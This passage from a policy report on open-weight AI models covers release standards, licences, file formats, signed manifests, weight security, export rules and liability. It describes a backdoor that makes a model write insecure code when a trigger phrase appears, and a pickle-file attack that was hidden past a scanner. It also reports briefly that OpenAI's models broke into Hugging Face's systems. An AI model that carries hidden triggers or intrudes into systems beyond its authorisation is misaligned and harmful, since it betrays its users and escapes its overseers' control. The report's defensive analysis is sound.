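The disagreement currently matters for only a few models. According to The Decoder, Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, believes that even the required description goes well beyond what most AI companies offer.

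A description of the training data is probably enough for a buyer who wants to know whether a model suits a task. It is much less useful to researchers, who cannot search it for the source of a fault. A list of web pages also becomes less useful as their owners change or delete them. A public funder should therefore require the data itself wherever the law allows, and let independent researchers inspect the rest in a secure facility. The drawback is that disclosure limits what a developer can train on, as the Apertus team found.

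### Licences and what developers can enforce

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices. The Open Source Initiative also accepts licences that require modified versions to carry the same terms. It doesn't accept limits on use, such as those in BLOOM's OpenRAIL licence, or limits on users, such as Moonshot's revenue threshold. Some developers also forbid people to use their models' outputs to train other models.

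To enforce a restriction, a developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible and be able to sue them. Revenue thresholds are the easiest to enforce, because a large hosting company advertises the models it sells, publishes accounts and has assets that a court can reach. Limits on use are much harder to enforce, because the developer can't see what people do on their own machines. After the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, Özcan and colleagues concluded that public access to weights was a more pressing concern than the wording of licences. A ban on dangerous uses may influence honest companies, but a funder shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

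It isn't clear which kind of licence suits weights. White and colleagues argue that software licences cover the code that defines a model's architecture, while the weights are data and need an open-data licence such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0. They warn that a developer who used the wrong kind might be able to demand royalties after many people had adopted the model, though no court has tested this. The Open Source Initiative leaves open whether weights need a licence at all. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, which might exclude someone who got the weights from a third party.

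White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of models on Hugging Face had no licence. They also found developers releasing fine-tuned versions of restricted models under Apache 2.0, which the original licences didn't allow. A buyer therefore has to check the licences of both the base model and the version it downloads.

### Documentation and test results

Under the framework, every release needs a model card, which describes intended uses and risks, and a data card, which summarises the training data. The developer must also report test results, give the name and version of each standard test, and publish in full any test it wrote itself.

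A standard should also require a private test, because the next developer can train on published questions. An independent institute would run the test on the original model and again after trying to remove its safeguards. For each result, the developer should state how much compute the model used per answer and whether filters outside the model were on. Results obtained with those filters can be misleading, because the download doesn't include them.

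### File formats that can run code

Python programmers have long saved models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, some of which call a function by name. In a legitimate file, the function might create an array of numbers. An attacker can substitute a function that runs operating-system commands, so that just opening the file installs a program that steals passwords.

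The safetensors format avoids this by storing no instructions, so the file cannot call a function. A header at the start of the file lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is raw numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. A bug in that program could still cause trouble.

A standard for distributing weights should require a file format that holds only data. White and colleagues require a format that works with popular software such as PyTorch, but a compatible format can still be unsafe. PyTorch's traditional format uses pickle, which can run code when a file is loaded, although recent versions of PyTorch block most function calls by default. The standard should also cover any scripts in the package, since some models need their own Python code to run, and that code can be malicious even if the weights file is safe.

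### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight in Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would change about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But an attacker who replaces the weights on a website can also replace the hash beside them. The developer therefore needs a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

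1. The developer creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes in several places outside the repository.
2. It calculates the hash of every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list, or manifest.
3. It uses the private key to sign the hash of the manifest, then publishes the manifest and signature with the weights.
4. The user checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid, the manifest came from someone who holds the private key.
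5. The user calculates the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest. A difference means that the file has changed.

An RSA example with very small numbers shows how the signature works. The developer multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, and publishes 33 and the exponent 3. Its private exponent is 7. If the manifest's hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ (16,384) is divided by 33, which is 16. The user raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changes the manifest and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private exponent, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

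Signature methods can also become less secure over time. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had just warned of mathematical discoveries by AI companies that could weaken some existing encryption, though officials saw no immediate or widespread threat. A standard should therefore call for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and require developers to re-sign old releases if a method becomes unsafe.

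A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved these exact files, but it gives no information about how the developer trained the model. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, then sign it, and every signature check would succeed. The checks would also succeed if an attacker altered the weights before the developer signed them. The signature also doesn't cover modified copies, such as the compressed versions of GLM-5.3 that other users published. People who download one of those have to trust whoever compressed it.

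Outsiders can check part of the training if the developer publishes the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. They pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them and compare the result with the later copy. Repeating 1% of Olmo 3's final training run would take about 14,000 GPU-hours and cost about $32,000. The two would match only approximately, because chips round numbers differently. Outsiders could still miss a few harmful documents in the published data.

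### What repositories check

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and for suspicious function calls in pickle files, and can remove malicious or illegal material. These scans don't catch everything. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes an attack in which an unusual compression method got malicious pickle files past PickleScan, a widely used scanner. It reports that the attack affected hundreds of models on Hugging Face, but doesn't identify the researchers who found them, so the number is uncertain.

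Hugging Face doesn't require a licence or certify that models are safe, and it hosts many "uncensored" models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends commercial scanners such as Protect AI's Guardian, which look for backdoors in a model's architecture and for attacks that start when the model runs. These scanners would probably miss harmful behaviour that a model learned in training.

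Popularity doesn't prove where a model came from either. In one attack, a fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face had a copied model card and showed about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers may have inflated that number.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. If developers had signed their weights, users could have checked for tampering themselves, but no signing method is yet standard for models.

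### Corrections after release

A developer can't force anyone to install a corrected version, but it can make corrections easy to find. It should number its versions, keep a public list of known faults, provide an address for reporting new ones and say how long it will keep fixing the model. If a version turns out to be dangerous, the developer should publish a signed warning.

Hosts can pass corrections to many users at once. On the day of Kimi K3's release, a warning to seven companies would have protected everyone who used the model through OpenRouter. People who run a model privately need a mailing list or software that checks for new versions. Fine-tuned models are harder to correct. A fix to Apertus, for example, reaches models derived from it only if their makers repeat the fine-tuning.

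### Securing weights that stay private

If a developer keeps its weights private, the standard has to cover how it protects them from theft. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5 (RAND, 2024). Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures it adds |
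|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with a second factor, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
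| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The speed limit at SL4 works because weights are so much larger than the answers a model gives. K3's download is about 12.5 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need 144 days at 1 megabit a second. A connection at the slower speed can still carry about 125,000 characters of text a second. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered the limit extremely useful, while others said it would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

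They also disagreed about the higher levels in general. A few thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

A task force of engineers and security specialists wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Staff would keep the weights in isolated areas, each within one building, and move large amounts of data only on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Current chips also fall short of the standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor to protect data in memory, and commercial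 designs don't guard against physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

The leading laboratories are far from that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. This supports Rosen's assessment, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. The evidence on Google DeepMind concerns its plans. AI Lab Watch, which tracks laboratories'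 safety commitments, notes that the company's framework recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, but finds too little detail to make the plans credible.

Keeping a model closed therefore protects it much better against ordinary criminals than against a determined state. Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the methods behind a model can leak in a brief conversation.

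### A checklist for buyers and funders

| Part | What to require | How a developer could comply and still miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | A stated openness class, and Class I for publicly funded models where the law allows | It publishes everything for a small model and only the weights for the large one with the same name |
| Licence | A recognised licence for each component, compatible with the base model's licence | It puts a permissive licence on the code and restrictions on the weights |
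| Documentation | Intended uses, known faults and specific data sources | It describes the data as "publicly available text" |
| Test results | Public and private tests, with filters off and after attempts to remove safeguards | It chooses favourable tests or submits a different version |
| File format | A data-only format, with any scripts listed and reviewed | It supplies safe weights that work only with an unreviewed script |
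| Proof of origin | A signed manifest, with the public key published elsewhere | It signs the full model but not the compressed versions most people use |
| Corrections | A fixed support period, a public fault list and warnings to hosts | It fixes faults only in a new model with a stricter licence |
| Private weights | An independent assessment against a stated RAND level | It secures the main copy and leaves another on a contractor's server |

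The Centre for Future Generations adds that public buyers should be able to leave a proprietary system and should prefer a model with published safety evaluations to an equally capable one without them. It advises against requiring open models where closed ones are clearly better.

A buyer of a finished model has little influence over its training data, but can refuse unsigned files and unsafe formats. A funder can ask for more, because it pays before the model exists. In the earlier $1 billion example, the funder could hold back 10% of the $300 million training budget until an outside team had verified the files, run the model and reproduced its published test results without the developer's help.

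## When governments may require permission to publish weights

A funder can write a release standard into its contracts, but a government needs a law to control models it doesn't fund. In early December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China did not ordinarily require developers to get approval before publishing weights. The EU imposes duties on developers, the United States has used export orders and voluntary tests, and China requires registration while it considers a licensing system.

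| | EU AI Act | US export rule, January 2025 | US testing framework, August 2026 | China's draft catalogue, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Withdrawn, never enforced | Voluntary | Draft, but registration is already compulsory |
| Trigger | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Sending abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A top American model | Restricted technology leaving China, including models above 2 trillion parameters |
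| Who must act | The developer | The exporter | The developer, if it takes part | The exporter |
| Treatment of open weights | Fewer duties below the threshold | Exempt | Reportedly exempt | Exempt if already public, otherwise an automatic licence |
| After publication | Duties continue, and the Commission can order a withdrawal | No control | No known duty | No control |

### The European Union's compute threshold

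The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

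This exemption ends at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Above that, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a very large scale. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose this risk despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model that it considers dangerous. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply from the Commission before it publishes the model.

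At the H100 speed and rental price assumed earlier, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million. Apertus, which took about 6 million GPU-hours, falls just below the threshold. The example $1 billion project would use about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in its final training run, so it would lose the exemption. Its $50 million set aside for security and outside testing would have to cover the extra duties.

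A fixed number of operations becomes a less accurate measure of danger as training methods improve. At the rate of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using about 1.3 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't capture most of the abilities that people add with little compute after pre-training, which is how GLM-5.3 gained much of its hacking ability. The Commission can add smaller models, but this helps only if somebody has tested them.

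The open-source exemption depends on a model's licence as well as its compute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if it limits its model to research or requires certain commercial users to obtain a separate licence. Many models that people call open source would not qualify. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the timetable for rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. It would not change the exemption or the compute threshold.

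The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would work well against a hosted model, but with open weights it could make the developer take down its own download page without deleting the copies other people already have.

### American export rules and the June 2026 order

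In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an export classification for model weights, 4E091. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes this as covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take about $160 million of rented computing on the same assumptions. A company needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less powerful than the best published one.

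The second exemption tied the rule to the moving baseline discussed earlier. Each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from the licence requirement, because restricting a model's weights achieves little when people can already download a better model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That month the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A new rule on access to chips formally removed it on 19 November 2026. The new rule also removed the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice of the change, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states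 that the government had never enforced the earlier rule. There is therefore no evidence of how well a licence for closed weights would have worked.

The US government has used export law against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (Ranasinghe, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order applied to foreign persons inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

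The government did not announce or publish the order at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Anthropic's account was the main source, though Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

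The June order's legal basis is doubtful because users of a hosted model receive answers but not weights, and it isn't clear that providing answers counts as an export. EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. The order had no published criteria and no deadline for a decision.

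Export law is poorly suited to open weights. American export rules generally exempt technology that anyone can obtain freely. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to a single data centre in many countries, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download. This exemption makes little sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, though it does if the aim is to keep a commercial or military advantage, which publication would destroy anyway.

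### Voluntary testing and the three bills

In August 2026 the White House met technology companies to discuss a voluntary framework for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. The meeting followed an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework would focus on top models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models.

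That exemption is still hard to confirm because, as of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had a copy, and calls it a "de facto" licensing system. A developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test from a government that recently switched off a competitor's model.

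By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
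- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Of these powers, only approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, could reliably stop an open release, because it lets the regulator act before the weights are published. It would also impose the longest wait.

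The definition of "advanced" would determine how many open models needed approval. If "advanced" meant close to the current frontier, most open releases would be exempt, because they trail it by several months. A fixed level of ability would cover more of them every year. The bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they deploy a new one, whether or not they release the weights.

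### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI. Chinese companies cannot export a technology on the banned list and need a licence for one on the restricted list.

The draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Whatever a model's size, the draft bans its export if it was trained on "core" national data and restricts it if it was trained on "important" data, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft also restricts AI agents above a certain level of performance and bans the export of those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive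 government work.

Whether a model needs permission to leave China depends as much on how it leaves as on what it can do. The ministry explained the differences in answers to journalists that Xinhua published the same day.

| Route | Treatment of a restricted model under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |
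| Installation on a foreign customer's machines | Licence required |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

Like the American Diffusion Rule, the draft is therefore oddly stricter about private transfers than about publication. A Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at a foreign bank, but would get an automatic one to publish the model's weights worldwide. Both governments seem more concerned about who gains from the technology than about how many people could misuse it. China also has a commercial reason to be lenient about publication, since open releases have helped its models win users abroad.

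The exception could be narrower than it looks. The draft bans the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restricts technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. If officials treated a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3, as malicious-code technology, its developer could not get any licence, automatic or otherwise.

The ministry took comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October and must continue until the final version takes effect. The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, which suit a sale to one customer much better than a file that anyone can download for free.

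Registration has not stopped open releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, registered and then completed their open releases. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the requirement was in force.

China could easily become stricter, because once developers have to apply for a licence, officials only need to stop granting it automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. For a ministry elsewhere that depends on new Chinese weights, a first refusal or approvals that begin to take weeks would be warning signs.

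### Kimi K3 under all three systems

Moonshot probably cannot use the EU's open-source exemption for Kimi K3, because the model's licence sets a condition for larger businesses. It would therefore have all four basic duties even if K3 were small enough to qualify.

K3 also has the duties for systemic risk if its training compute passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The earlier formula multiplies six by parameters and tokens, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. If K3 used 50 billion parameters per token, it would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. If it used 100 billion, it would need only about 17 trillion. A model this large could easily pass the threshold, but its total of 2.8 trillion parameters is not enough to show whether it did.

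No US federal rule required Moonshot to get permission before publishing K3. The Diffusion Rule covered closed weights, and the government never enforced it. The August framework concerns American developers and reportedly leaves out open models. A future approval law might require foreign developers to apply before offering a model to Americans, but the government would have little power over a company with no staff or assets in the country.

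K3 exceeds China's 2-trillion-parameter limit, but its weights were public before the ministry announced the draft, so it falls outside the controls. Moonshot could sell API access to a larger successor without a licence. To publish the successor's weights, Moonshot would have to register now, or obtain an automatic licence once the draft takes effect. It would need an ordinary licence to install the unpublished model on a foreign company's machines.

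K3's developer therefore has the most duties in Europe, although it is based elsewhere. None of the three regulatory systems would have stopped K3's release.

### Can a ban work once copies exist?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) examine whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. A government could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Even if only one in a thousand early downloads of GLM-5.3 produced a lasting copy, about 400 would remain.

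A ban could still make a model much harder to use. Governments can order repositories to remove it and commercial hosts to stop serving it. Most businesses would obey, and many private users would lose access because they cannot run a large model themselves. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The people a ban is meant to stop are among the least likely to obey it. Twenty H100s, enough to load K3, cost about $46 an hour at the earlier rental price. A criminal who has kept a copy could rent them for a weekend unless the cloud company checks what its customers run. Smaller models need less hardware, and some run on an ordinary laptop. A ban after publication would therefore reduce legitimate use more than determined misuse, though it could stop casual offenders and make large attacks more expensive.

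A ban works better before publication than after, because it can delay a dangerous ability while defenders prepare and it avoids the hopeless task of tracing copies. But if only one country delays its developers, people there can download a similar model from another country. The main exception is a model well ahead of every open model in the world, which has no substitute.

Foreign governments have another reason to resist a ban. When the June order cut off Anthropic's customers, a European hospital that had downloaded an open model would have kept working. If its government then banned foreign weights for safety reasons, the hospital would again depend on services that another government could switch off.

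### Whether weights are protected speech

The First Amendment of the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, especially laws that require permission before someone publishes, known as prior restraint. If weights are speech, a licensing system would have to meet a much stricter test than ordinary safety regulation.

American courts have not settled whether the government may require permission to publish weights, but they faced a similar question about encryption software in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish certain source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals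 court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Courts have also accepted limits on code because of what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court treated the program as speech, but decided that the government needed a less compelling justification because the order targeted the program's function.

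Weights seem closer to the DVD program than to an article about encryption. No person writes or reads K3's 2.8 trillion numbers the way programmers write and read source code, and most people who download them do so to run the model. On the other side, researchers do study weights and publish them to share their results. A court might well give weights some protection but allow a narrow restriction for a serious danger. A licence requirement for every model would be much harder to defend than one for models that had shown dangerous abilities in a specified test.

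In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) concludes that the status of weights is unclear, but that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because the protections would add little burden and would prevent some of the abuses that make licensing dangerous. They might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and prove that the ban was lawful. Under similar rules for weights, a developer could publish if the regulator missed its deadline.

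A Chinese company publishing weights from Beijing has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans could therefore challenge a ban on downloading Chinese models as unconstitutional, even though the models' developers could not.

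### Liability for modified versions

A government could let developers publish freely but make them pay for the harm that follows. This would give developers a reason to test their models carefully, without a regulator having to approve each one. But much of the harm may come from versions that somebody else has modified.

Suppose a developer were liable for all harm from its model and every version derived from it. If one download in a million led to a $100 million claim, the 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month would create an expected cost of about $41 million. The probability and claim size are invented, but the cost grows with the number of users, while a free download brings in no revenue. Judging by Jamison and Yu's estimates of what openness already costs, many companies could afford little more.

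Such a liability rule would probably end most open releases of very capable models by universities and small companies, which could not pay a large claim or easily insure against one. A company like Amazon could pay, so the rule might leave open releases mainly to the largest companies. Developers abroad might ignore the rule.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a milder rule, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from modified copies. The original developer's responsibility would have ended only when someone else spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on further training. A developer could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, so it would not have had to insure against everything other people might do with its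 model.

The EU puts more responsibility on the person who changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $5 million in chip rental. Removing a model's refusals by training on 100 million tokens with 50 billion active parameters, for example, takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/100,000 of that threshold. The makers of most "uncensored" versions therefore have no such duties.

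The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a university that publishes a model for research. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it becomes liable as a manufacturer, but an injured person may have nobody to sue if an anonymous user made the dangerous version.

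The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for the unintended actions of "their" models, so it would also have to settle whether a model still belongs to its developer after someone else has retrained it. A reasonable compromise is to hold developers responsible for modifications they could foresee and test for, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer that skipped the test would be liable for the harm the test would have revealed, while one that ran it honestly and published the result would not be liable for every later misuse.

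### Does exempting open models leave the largest gap?

The August framework reportedly exempts open models, which developers cannot recall after release, and covers closed models, which they can still correct. If the government's purpose is to prevent misuse, this is backwards. The best defence of the exemption is that open models are weaker, which was a fair argument in August, judging by the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3.

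In June the Commerce Department kept Mythos 5 from every foreign national. Five months later, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had similar cyber capabilities. An exemption based on how a developer releases a model becomes outdated as open models improve. A threshold based on measured ability would have covered K3.1 Pro.

Ending the American exemption would close only part of the gap, because the strongest open models are Chinese. If American open models had to wait two months for approval, some users would switch to Chinese ones. CAISI can test foreign open models as soon as they are public, but by then it can only warn people.

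But foreign developers may agree to earlier tests, as Moonshot did with K3 although no law required it. AsiaOne reports that China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September. The two governments could use these to exchange test results before a major open release, which China's government would already know about from its registration system.

A government could require permission to publish a domestic model's weights only if the model, tested with its safeguards removed, exceeded a published level of dangerous ability. The government could give the regulator a fixed period of about four weeks to object. Most open models would need no permission. If a comparable model were already public, the regulator would have to approve the release unless it could show that the new model added a substantial risk. The regulator would also need to compare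 each release with a fixed baseline, so that small increases in risk did not add up unnoticed.

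## Choosing where a model is hosted

A hospital or ministry can host an open-weight model itself or choose among many other hosts. It can use a closed model only through the developer or a cloud company that the developer has approved.

### Five arrangements

| Host | Who sees the data? | Who can cut off service? | Who can change the model? | Who can detect misuse? | Who pays for idle hardware? |
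|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, its cloud supplier or its government | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, and the developer if the contract allows | The hyperscaler or its government, and often the developer of a closed model | The hyperscaler picks the version, but only the developer can alter a closed model | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, unless the customer has reserved chips |
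| An independent host of open weights | The host | The host, or whoever rents it the machines | The host | The host | The host |
| A national or public data centre | The public operator | The government that funds it | The operator | The operator | Taxpayers |
| The user's own machines | The user | Nobody at short notice, apart from the electricity company | The user | Only the user | The user |

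Closed services still dominate business use. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' API use.

A user's prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches the chips that run the model. Umans, a small self-funded host, runs Kimi K3 partly on Amazon's machines, and many customers reach hosts like it through the OpenRouter marketplace. Each company in the chain can interrupt the service, and more than one may see the prompts. Having many hosts also makes misuse harder to detect, because an attacker can send each step of an attack to a different host.

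### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

A host has to keep all of a model's weights in its chips' memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's page for the model, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The model uses only 104 billion of them for each token, but it may need any of the others for the next one. At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take up

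2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

K3's download is about 1,560 gigabytes, slightly too large for a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips, which has 1,536 gigabytes. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the model would fit with a little room to spare. MXFP4 stores an extra 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits and the total to about 1,490 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the parts that Moonshot left uncompressed, including the attention layers. If these have about 50 billion parameters at 16 bits each, they account for the other 70 gigabytes.

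K3 therefore needs either two such servers or one with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2,304 in total. Even then, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, says that K3 "can barely fit".

The remaining 744 gigabytes, or 93 per chip, have to hold the model's working memory for every conversation in progress. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), about a rival serving program, gives the amounts when eight chips share the model:

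memory per chip = 54 megabytes + 27 kilobytes × number of tokens

A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is normal for an AI agent working on software, takes about 2.75 gigabytes of memory on each chip. In theory the server could hold 33 of these conversations. The serving software needs memory too, and in LMSYS's test the eight chips had room for only 1.5 million tokens, or 15 such conversations. Dividing the record of each conversation among the chips, instead of copying it to all eight, raised the capacity to 12.2 million tokens.

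Large hosts have an advantage because K3's weights take up so much memory. One copy fills 68% of the memory in a single B300 server, but only about 8% in a group of 64 B300s, which leaves much more for serving paying users. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips.

### When owning beats renting

Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports tests of one B300 server on requests with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. While sending each user at least 32 output tokens a second, the server produced 552 a second in total, or 17.4 billion a year if it were never idle.

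Buying the same work from Moonshot costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Every million tokens of output in this test required 8.192 million tokens of input, so the price is

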